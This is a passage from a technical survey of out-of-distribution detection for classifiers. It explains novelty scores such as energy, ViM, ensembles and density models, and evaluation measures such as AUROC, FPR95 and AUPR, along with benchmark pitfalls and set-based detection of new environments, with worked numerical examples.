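One novelty score is one minus the classifier's highest estimated class probability. Chow's rule compares the same quantity, computed from the true probabilities, with the rejection loss under 0/1 loss. Using this score assumes that a classifier is less confident on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this is true on average for images, text and speech. But the probabilities were misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score can still be useful if the classifier is even more confident about real digits, because detection depends on the order of the scores. That order can also be wrong,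 because a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as inputs move away from the data along almost any line.

The energy score uses the class scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_i(x))

Unlike softmax probabilities, energy depends on the overall level of the class scores. An input with class scores of 10 and 2 and another with scores of 5 and −3 both have a top probability of 0.9997, but their energies are about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

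Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data and that training lowers it for in-distribution inputs. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding 5 to every class score at an input lowers the energy by 5 without changing the probabilities or the loss. Energy can also fail far from the data. If two class scores grow as 2α and α with distance α along a line away from the data, the energy is close to −2α for large α, so inputs look more familiar the farther away they are.

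### Combining features and outputs

A classifier's final layer often turns many features into fewer class scores, which loses information. According to Yousefzadeh, a typical Swin Transformer image classifier has 1,536 features in its last hidden layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes. The features can therefore change in at least 536 independent directions without affecting any class score, and a novelty score based only on the class scores cannot detect such a change.

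Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources of information. They find the principal subspace, which contains the directions in which the training features vary most, and take the part r(x) of an input's feature vector that lies outside it. For ranking inputs, their score is equivalent to

s(x) = α‖r(x)‖ + E(x)

The constant α puts both terms on a similar scale. It is the average of the largest class score on the training data, divided by the average length of r(x). If these averages are 10 and 2, then α = 5. A typical input, with an r(x) of length 2 and an energy of −10, has a score of 5 × 2 − 10 = 0. An input with the same energy but an r(x) of length 4 has a score of 5 × 4 − 10 = 10, even though its energy is typical.

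ViM relies on in-distribution features staying close to a flat subspace, and on OOD inputs either leaving that subspace or having low class scores. It can't detect an OOD input that stays close to the subspace and has high class scores.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models that designers train separately on the same task. Its disagreement is a novelty score that follows the model-based definition of extrapolation. For classifiers, a common measure is

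s(x) = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. If two models both give two classes 50% each, the score is 0: the models agree that the label is uncertain. If one model gives the first class 99% and the other gives it 1%, their average is again 50%, but the score is 0.64. The score thus separates ambiguity from disagreement.

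Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that disagreement disappears as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, statistically approximating the uncertainty about its final layer. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse.

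The objection is stronger for semantic shift than for covariate shift. If the true label is one of the known classes, the models may disagree less because the data are sufficient to determine the label, so there is less reason to abstain. If the input belongs to a new class, every available label is wrong even when the models agree.

### Training a model to abstain

A classifier can also learn to abstain as one of its outputs. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, add an abstention class, numbered K + 1, to the K ordinary classes and train it on a collection of outliers. The loss is

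E_in[−log p(Y | X)] + E_out[−log p(K + 1 | X)]

where the first average is over the training data and the second over the outliers. The novelty score is the probability of the abstention class. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used 100,000 unlabeled images from a larger collection as outliers.

This method relies on future OOD inputs resembling the outliers more than the known classes. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledged that a single extra class might not cover every kind of OOD input, but found that it worked well on their benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested it with much less varied outliers. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the abstention class. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

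Outlier exposure, a related method, trains the model to give all the known classes equal probabilities on outliers instead of adding an extra class. Li and colleagues found that this can do harm under covariate shift, where the model should often still answer. In their CIFAR-10 test, it reduced accuracy on shifted images by over 10%.

Deep Gamblers, one of the training methods in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, adds an abstention output but doesn't require outliers. It treats a prediction as a bet, with the loss

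−log(p_y + p_(K+1)/o)

where p_y is the probability of the correct label, p_(K+1) is the share that the model keeps in reserve, and o is the payoff for a correct bet. Suppose that o = 1.25 and that the likeliest class has a true probability of q. The loss is then lowest when the model keeps a share of 5(1 − q) in reserve, up to a maximum of 1. It keeps half in reserve at q = 0.9 and everything at q = 0.8 or below. The model learns this behavior from ambiguous training inputs, so nothing in the loss determines how much it keeps in reserve for a novel one.

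### Density models

Designers can also estimate the training density and use s(x) = −log p_train(x) as the novelty score instead of a distance. Neural networks called deep generative models can learn this density, but by 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, had shown that these models can assign a higher likelihood to OOD images than to images like those they were trained on.

Novelty scores based on density can fail partly because the densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples. Take 100 independent standard normal variables. The density is highest where all of them are zero, about e⁵⁰ times its value at a typical sample. But practically no samples fall near that point, because 100 variables are almost never all close to zero at once. If OOD inputs were concentrated there, they would have lower novelty scores than nearly all the training data. Li and colleagues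 note that detectors can look for typical inputs instead of dense regions, but that different definitions of "typical" can lead to very different decisions.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that the trouble with density models is one case of a wider problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), but the training data provide information only about p_ID(x).

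Their simplest example has in-distribution inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact model of the training density gives −3 a higher novelty score than 2, because −3 is farther from the mean. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the in-distribution density as under the OOD one, while 2 is about seven times as likely under the OOD density. The usual measure for comparing scores is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. It is 0.86 for the exact density and 0.92 for the likelihood ratio. A badly wrong density model, with its mean far below zero, would also come close to 0.92, because it would rank inputs in the same order as the ratio.

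Using −log p_train(x) therefore amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space. Whether a spread is even depends on how the inputs are expressed. Replacing a variable with its logarithm makes an even spread uneven and can change the order of the scores, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

Li and colleagues asked whether the features used by feature-based scores still contain the difference between the two distributions. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports a related failure with ink marks on images. For one feature-based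 score, the AUROC was 0.825 when the marks looked similar to the part of the image that the classifier relies on, and 0.562 when they did not.

Even if the features contain the difference, a detector may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose the most informative feature directions for the Mahalanobis score, which raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one kind of OOD image made detection worse for others, so designers can't choose them without knowing which shift to expect.

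Another problem with output-based scores is that they measure uncertainty about the label. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have more than one label, so a classifier is often unsure about them even though they are in distribution. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Combining features with outputs, as ViM does, didn't consistently solve either problem.

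There is no direct rebuttal of the paper so far, but *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look much worse than it is. On a set of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because memos, the supposedly OOD class, had been left in the data that defined what was normal. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and the corrected tests support that argument. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier trained with labeled OOD examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

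Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best score depends on how a network arranges its classes in feature space, which designers can measure without OOD data. They used a rule based on these measurements to shortlist scores for a network design the rule had not been fitted to. On average, the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best available score by 55–80% less than any single fixed score did. The rule helps designers choose among existing scores, but it can't recover a difference that the features have lost.

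Designers who know which shift to expect can do better by estimating the likelihood ratio directly. The bike model has no winter rentals to learn from, but winter weather records are easy to find. Its designers could compare these with the autumn records to estimate p_winter(x)/p_autumn(x), which would be high for a hard frost and much lower for a mild, dry day. The ratio would show which days are more typical of winter than of autumn, but not which days the rental forecast gets wrong.

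## What does AUROC measure, and how well do detectors score?

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a novelty score ranks inputs. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as one half. According to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), researchers adopted AUROC and a related measure, AUPR, because neither requires them to choose a threshold.

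### The ROC curve

A model with a reject option does need a threshold, and every threshold produces two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the model flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the false-alarm rate, or the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Suppose five in-distribution inputs have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four OOD inputs have scores of 3.5, 5, 7 and 8. With a threshold above 8, the model flags nothing. As the threshold falls, both rates rise:

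| Lowest score flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2/4 | 0/5 |
| 6 | 2/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 3.5 | 4/4 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 4/4 | 5/5 |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for all thresholds. In this example, the area under it consists of three rectangles:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.85

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each in-distribution input with each OOD input makes 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The OOD input at 3.5 scores higher than three of the in-distribution inputs, the one at 5 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. That puts 17 of the 20 pairs in the right order, or 0.85. The two results match because each in-distribution input adds to the area a strip 1/5 wide and as high as the share of OOD inputs that score above it.

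AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms doesn't change it. If every in-distribution input scored 0.500 and every OOD input 0.501, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a small error in setting the threshold would make the detector classify every input the same way. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (Hahn, Voets and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alternative, the area under the threshold curve, that accounts for the separation between the scores.

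### Scores of 0.5 and below

A random score has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores the OOD input in a pair as more familiar than the in-distribution one. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

Detectors can do much worse than chance. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the log-likelihood from a generative model trained on ImageNet-200, a smaller version of ImageNet, could be used to detect corrupted copies of the photographs. The average AUROC over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity was 0.255. For reduced contrast it was 0.003, which means that the model gave the low-contrast image a higher likelihood than the untouched one in 99.7% of pairs. The model gave high likelihoods to blurred and washed-out images, which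 contain little fine detail. For impulse noise, which adds detail, the AUROC was 0.82.

Reversing the score would raise the average AUROC to 0.745, but only someone who already knew which corruptions to expect would have a reason to do it. The AUROC for impulse noise would fall to 0.18, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the reversal would lower the method's average from 0.583 to 0.417. Viviers and colleagues instead proposed a score that counts both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods as novel, and accounts for how steeply the likelihood changes around the image. This score averaged 0.723 on ImageNet-200 and 0.749 on CIFAR-10.

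### The best possible score

No novelty score can have a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio, Λ(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to decide which of two known distributions an observation came from. Let A be the set of inputs where Λ(x) is above some threshold t, and let B be any other set whose false positive rate is no higher than A's. Then at every input

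(1_A(x) − 1_B(x)) · (p_OOD(x) − t · p_ID(x)) ≥ 0

where 1_A(x) is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B. Inside A, neither factor is negative, and outside A, neither is positive. Summing over all inputs gives

TPR(A) − TPR(B) ≥ t · (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) ≥ 0

A model that flags A therefore detects at least as many OOD inputs as one that flags B. Since this is true at every threshold, the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio is never below that of any other score, and its AUROC is at least as large.

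The best possible AUROC is often below 1, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose that 40% of winter days have exactly the same mix of weather as autumn and the other 60% have weather that never occurs in autumn. The ideal score ranks the 60% above every autumn day but ranks the rest against autumn days no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An AUROC of 0.8 can therefore come from a mediocre detector on an easy task or the best possible detector on a hard one.

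### FPR95 and AUPR

Many papers also report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. Its meaning depends on which class researchers call positive, which varies between papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treat in-distribution inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the model accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Other papers treat OOD inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the model flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake.

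The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose in-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. FPR95 is 25% if in-distribution inputs are the positive class and 61% if OOD inputs are. The AUROC is 0.91 either way, as long as the sign of the score matches the choice of positive class. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* warns that published papers sometimes use the same name, FPR95 or AUPR, for different measures.

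AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive. With OOD as the positive class, a common way to compute AUPR is to lower the threshold to each OOD input's score in turn and average the precision at those thresholds. In the example with nine inputs, the precision is 1 at scores 8 and 7, 3/4 at 5 and 4/6 at 3.5, so the AUPR is about 0.85.

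If every in-distribution input in that example occurred ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.85. But there would be ten false alarms before the OOD input at 5 and twenty before the one at 3.5, and the AUPR would fall to 0.60. AUPR therefore depends on how common the positive class is, and *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) recommends it as more informative when positives are rare. That only helps if the rare class is the positive one. A random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, so if 99% of the inputs are in distribution and are treated as positive, a random score reaches about 0.99.

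### When OOD inputs are rare

A detector with excellent error rates can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it flags 95% of OOD inputs and only 5% of in-distribution ones, and 1 input in 100 is OOD. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD,

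precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If OOD and in-distribution inputs were equally common, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. When 1 input in 100 is OOD, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1% for at least half of the alarms to be correct. At the detector's current rate, a specialist who reviews every rejected scan would read about five ordinary scans for each OOD one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a review and the harm from a missed case.

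Rarity also matters when choosing a point on the ROC curve. For a model that predicts weld quality, Hahn and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the validation inputs the model had classified correctly from those it had got wrong, as measured by TPR − FPR (Youden's J). This rule doesn't account for how common each class is. In the example with nine inputs, J is largest when the model flags every score of 3.5 or more, which catches all OOD inputs but also flags 40% of in-distribution ones. If only 1 input in 100 were OOD, fewer than 3% of those alarms would be correct. Flagging only scores of 7 or more would catch half of the OOD inputs with no false alarms.

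### Near and far test sets

AUROC also depends on which OOD inputs researchers test. They usually call a test set "near" if its classes resemble the training classes and "far" if they don't. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They averaged each AUROC over 100 random splits of the data. The table shows four of the eight scores they tested, all without outliers in training. The relation score compares an input with a network of similarities among the training images.

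| Training data | OOD images | Energy | Nearest neighbors | Mahalanobis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures (far) | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits (far) | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.822 | 0.636 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures (far) | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.927 |
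| CIFAR-100 | Digits (far) | 0.659 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.761 |

Swapping the two CIFAR sets lowered every score by at least 0.12, even though the images were the same. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images for each. Its training data are more varied, so unfamiliar images stand out less.

Far datasets aren't always easier to detect than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the Mahalanobis score detected ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 much better than handwritten digits, and the energy score also did worse on the digits. The relation score did better on the digits, where it was the best of the four, than on CIFAR-10, where it was the worst. If a researcher tested only one of these sets, the detector they recommended would depend on which set they chose.

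A detector with a high AUROC on a near set can still miss many of its images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.951 against CIFAR-100. At a false positive rate of 5%, it flagged 77% of the CIFAR-100 images. With the two datasets swapped, its AUROC was 0.822 and it flagged 41% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues warn that a poor choice of OOD classes can make detection look too easy. If a model has learned to recognize Labradors and cocker spaniels, birds are much easier to detect as OOD than huskies. The researchers therefore also split CIFAR-100 so that each broad group had some classes in training and others held out as OOD. The best of the eight scores reached an AUROC of 0.814 on that test.

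They also repeated the experiments with outliers in training, drawn from the same collection as the OOD test images but from different classes. When the training data were CIFAR-100 and the OOD images were digits, the energy score's AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.971, and some other scores reached 1.000. But a network trained on some digits may just learn what a scanned digit looks like, which would not help it detect other kinds of novelty. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the energy score's AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.738, and the Mahalanobis score's fell from 0.822 to 0.764.

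Another complication is that the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains one of the OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet. The classes in that set were new to the final classifier, but the network had already learned features for them.

### Faults in a test set

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports two faults in a widely used benchmark for object detection, the task of drawing boxes around the objects in an image and labeling them. One fault was that the supposedly OOD images contained known classes, such as people and dining tables. The benchmark counted every box in those images as an error, so the OOD detector was expected to flag even a correctly labeled person.

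The other fault was that AUROC covered only the boxes the model drew. If the model missed a camel, there was no box to score and the AUROC didn't change. In one combination of model and test set, the model drew no boxes in 59% of the images, so the reported AUROC was computed from the remaining 41%.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, sorted the rest into near, far and "farther" sets, and added measures that count overlooked objects. The models located near objects more easily than far ones, but also mistook near objects for a known class more often. AUROC alone would not have shown this difference.

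### Architecture and training

Detector rankings change with the network as well as the test set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on two main kinds of network. They grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by distance in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The grouping depends on the training data. For example, photographs of house numbers were mid for networks trained on the CIFAR sets but far for those trained on Tiny ImageNet.

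Energy and the largest class score did best on near sets for convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters. On these networks, scores based on distances to class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as the OOD images became less similar to the training data. On vision transformers, most of the leading scores on mid and far sets measure, as ViM does, how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the principal subspace. These rankings come from risk-coverage curves instead of AUROC, and they compare OOD inputs only with in-distribution inputs that the network classified correctly. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores by FPR95 instead, the original winner remained in the leading group in 83% of cases.

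A detector's AUROC depends on the network's training recipe, even when the architecture is fixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. No detector was best for all the networks. The average AUROC rose with the networks' accuracy at first, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images.

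The shortlisting rule of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier uses the network itself to predict the best detector. It works well between convolutional networks, but on vision transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, it did no better than a random shortlist of the same length. So for most new networks, designers still have to test several detectors on OOD data and hope that the shift in deployment is similar.

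### A high AUROC from elapsed time

In data collected over time, a score can have a high AUROC without detecting the shift. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) shows this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft in runs of up to 500 steps, and one of nine faults, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, begins at step 166. Eight detectors each give every step a novelty score.

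Computing AUROC in the obvious way, by comparing the steps after the fault with the steps before it, can give a high score to a detector that doesn't respond to the fault. The steps after the fault come later in the run, and a landing spacecraft behaves differently late in its descent even when nothing is wrong. For example, a detector that only counted steps would have an AUROC of 1.

Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by scoring fault-free runs and labeling the later steps as anomalous anyway. A detector with no bias toward late steps would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from similar normal ones, reached 0.812, and five others were between 0.64 and 0.68.

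They correct for this by comparing scores after the fault with scores from the same steps of a fault-free run that started from the same random seed. The step counter's AUROC would then fall to 0.5, because both groups contain the same step numbers. The average for Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, barely above chance. The best detector, which predicts the spacecraft's next state and scores the prediction error, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. These results come from one simulated task and one trained agent, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

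Any comparison between an earlier period and a later one can have this problem. If the bike model's inputs included the date, a distance-based score would separate autumn from winter perfectly, but it would also flag every ordinary day of the following autumn. Its designers could check for this by scoring days from a later autumn held out of training.

With time matched, AUROC still varied from fault to fault. The best detector for each fault scored at least 0.997 on sensor noise, sensor dropout, scrambled readings and an abrupt shift in the readings. The best result for delayed readings was only 0.697, because each delayed reading is itself normal. The best result was 0.636 for a fault that changed the spacecraft's motion only when it fired its main engine. AUROC also depended on the strength of the fault. When the fault altered the motion at every step, the prediction-error detector's AUROC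 rose from 0.608 at the mildest setting to 0.927 at the strongest.

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it had given to held-out normal data. Most faulty steps scored higher than their normal counterparts but below that threshold. On average, the detector took 272 of the 334 steps after the fault to raise an alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334. A detector based on summary statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

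## Can a group of inputs reveal a new environment that one input cannot?

A single input may fit several environments equally well, but a group of inputs from one environment also shows how often each kind of input occurs. For example, a day at 8 degrees could be in autumn or winter, but a month of mostly near-freezing days is very unlikely to be in autumn.

Suppose a weather variable is normally distributed with the same spread in both seasons, but its winter mean is half a standard deviation lower. A novelty score computed from one day's value can't have an AUROC above 0.64. The average over n independent days has the same difference in means but a spread √n times smaller, so its AUROC is Φ(0.5√n/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 0.96 for 25 days and 0.9998 for 100.

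### Summarizing a set of inputs

Müller and colleagues train a neural network, the set-encoder, to summarize a set of inputs from one environment. It processes each input separately and averages the results, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter. For example, if the inputs were daily temperatures and the network computed each temperature and its square, the two averages would determine the set's mean and variance. A second network predicts the label of an input x from x and the summary. For each training example, the researchers draw other inputs from the same environment, without their labels, and adjust both networks to reduce the prediction loss. Training therefore requires knowing which inputs come from the same environment.

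The novelty score of a new set is the distance from its summary to the nearest training summaries. If the score is above the threshold, usually the 95th percentile of scores for held-out sets, the model treats the whole set as coming from a new environment.

One test used simulated data from five overlapping environments. An input of 2.5 could have come from any of three of them. A classifier identified the environment correctly from one input 86% to 91% of the time, depending on which environment was left out of training. With a set of 32 inputs, it was always right. Environments that were closer together required larger sets.

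### When does context improve the prediction?

The other inputs in the set, which Müller and colleagues call the context, can also improve the prediction itself. In the simulated data, y rises with x inside each environment, but environments with higher x have lower y, so a line through the pooled data slopes downward, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. A model that can identify the environment from the context can use that environment's upward-sloping line instead.

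Müller and colleagues state three criteria in terms of the input X, the label Y, the environment E and the set S. The mutual information I(A; B | C) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A, on average, when C is already known, and it is zero if B adds nothing.

1. The set adds information about the label: I(S; Y | X) > 0.
2. The set adds information about the environment: I(E; S | X) > 0.
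3. The environment adds information about the label: I(Y; E | X) > 0.

The first criterion is the benefit that designers want, and it requires the other two. Once the environment is known, the set adds no information about this input or its label, so it can help predict the label only by providing information about the environment. But the second and third criteria don't guarantee the first. Suppose that two environments have identical inputs but different labels, while a third has different inputs. A set can identify the third environment, but it can't separate the first two, where knowing the environment would help predict the label. If the set always identifies the environment, the third criterion is enough to guarantee the first.

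Context can fail to help, as two image datasets show. In PACS, which contains several image styles, a single image is enough to identify the environment 99.7% of the time, so a set can add almost nothing. In OfficeHome, using sets of four images raises this figure from 86% to 98%, but giving the classifier the environment does not improve its predictions, so the third criterion is not met.

Context can change whether a model should abstain even when it doesn't change the predicted label. In Colored MNIST, when a digit's shape and color indicate the same label, that label has a probability of 0.964 in the first training environment and 0.923 in the second. With a rejection cost of 0.05, a model following Chow's rule would predict in the first environment and abstain in the second.

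Under pure covariate shift, P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, so I(Y; E | X) = 0 and context can't improve an ideal predictor. A set of inputs can still reveal the new environment, because P(X) has changed. But training a set-encoder only to improve predictions does little to make it preserve a difference that doesn't affect the label. Designers who expect covariate shift may do better to train the encoder to recognize environments.

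### Bike rentals in winter

Müller and colleagues' bike-rental experiment compared a model that used context with one that did not. On new data from the training seasons, the mean squared error was 2.09 with context and 2.21 without it. In winter, these errors rose to 5.7 and 6.08. Both models predicted the square root of the hourly rental count, so for an hour with 100 rentals, either model's typical error grew from about 30 rentals to about 50.

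The set score separated winter from the training seasons with an AUROC of 100%, compared with only 58.2% for the same kind of score computed from the features of single inputs. Context barely helped the model predict winter rentals, but it showed that the model was in a new environment, where a reject option would be useful.

### Falling back on another model

A model that detects a new environment can switch to a different predictor instead of abstaining. Müller and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, with one model that relied on color and an invariant model that relied only on shape. The system used the color model unless the novelty score was above the threshold, in which case it switched to the invariant model.

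| Predictor | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, sets of 1,024 images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, single images | 84.0% | 14.0% |
| Best possible | 85.0% | 75.0% |

Switching with sets lowered performance by only half a percentage point in the training environments, about what a 5% false-alarm rate would cause, and matched the invariant model in the third environment. With single images, the results imply that the system switched for only about 6% of images in the third environment, barely above its false-alarm rate.

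A better single-image score could not have helped much. The two cues, shape and color, agree on only 30% of images in the third environment, compared with 70% and 65% in the training environments. With a 5% false-alarm rate, even the ideal test on one image would flag only about 11% of images from the third environment. In a set of 1,024 images, the cues agree on about 307 instead of 717 or 666, and the standard deviation is only about 15. A set can reveal the shift because reversing the association between color and label also changes how often each shape and color occur together. If the labels changed but the mix of inputs did not, no set of unlabeled inputs could reveal the change.

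The experiment assumed that a good fallback was available. Müller and colleagues trained the invariant model on data in which color had no association with the label, and designers usually won't have such data. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, found that responding to a shift can be harder than detecting it. A simulated walking robot had to cope with a torso three or five times as heavy as in training. Its controller could detect the change, but penalizing risky plans, retraining the controller and applying one general correction either failed to improve its walking or made it worse under the original conditions. Small corrections trained separately for each kind of shift helped, but they required experience of that shift.

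### Is a set-encoder necessary?

The bike experiment compares a score that uses many inputs with a score that uses one, so it doesn't show how much the set-encoder itself contributes. If the single-input scores had normal distributions with equal spread, simply averaging them over 100 independent inputs would raise the AUROC from 0.58 to about 0.98.

Researchers had used groups for OOD detection before. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) found that scores based on the likelihood of individual images failed, and instead relied on how some networks process a batch of images together. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) compared a network's internal responses to different groups of inputs with a permutation test, which checks whether randomly regrouping the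 inputs would produce a difference as large.

A two-sample test is the standard way to check whether two groups come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of training days but 80% of new days are colder than 5 degrees, the gap is at least 0.5. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) applied this test to each of a classifier's softmax outputs and divided the 5% significance level by the number of outputs to correct for multiple tests. They tried this method, called black box shift detection, on many simulated shifts in images of digits and objects, some of them very small. It detected 19% of the shifts with 10 inputs, 47% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. It needs no set-encoder and was the best method overall in their comparison.

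When there are several training environments, a two-sample test should compare the new set with each one separately and report novelty only if the set differs from all of them. Comparing it with the pooled data could flag a set of spring days as new even though spring is a known season, because spring days differ from the mix of spring, summer and autumn. A set-encoder's nearest-neighbor score does something similar without separate tests, because a spring set only has to be close to other spring sets to count as familiar.

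### Few environments and mixed sets

The bike model had three training environments and the Colored MNIST model had two. Thousands of sets drawn from three seasons are still examples of only three environments. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to further sets from those seasons, not to new environments that happen to be harmless. Larger sets can cause more false alarms in such environments because they vary less by chance. A spring slightly wetter than those in the training data is then more likely to be flagged as new, even if the rental forecast is just as good.

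The method also assumes that the inputs in a set are a random sample from one environment. In deployment, the easiest set to collect is a run of consecutive hours. A cold week in October might then look like a new season, because its hours are similar to one another and don't represent autumn as a whole.

A new environment is harder to detect when only some of the inputs come from it. If a tenth do, the average moves a tenth as far, so a test needs about 100 times as many inputs to distinguish the group from ordinary inputs equally well. Rabanser and colleagues found that with 1,000 inputs, their test detected 84% of shifts when images were altered throughout the set but only 54% when a tenth of them were. Such a test also gives one answer for the whole group, so a hospital that receives a few unusual scans among many ordinary ones still needs a score for each scan.

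### Novelty without harm

Even a perfect detector of new environments may cause a model to abstain when it would do well. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken across half of a full rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their method detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The method also detected a harmless difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, where the sixes had slightly different slants.

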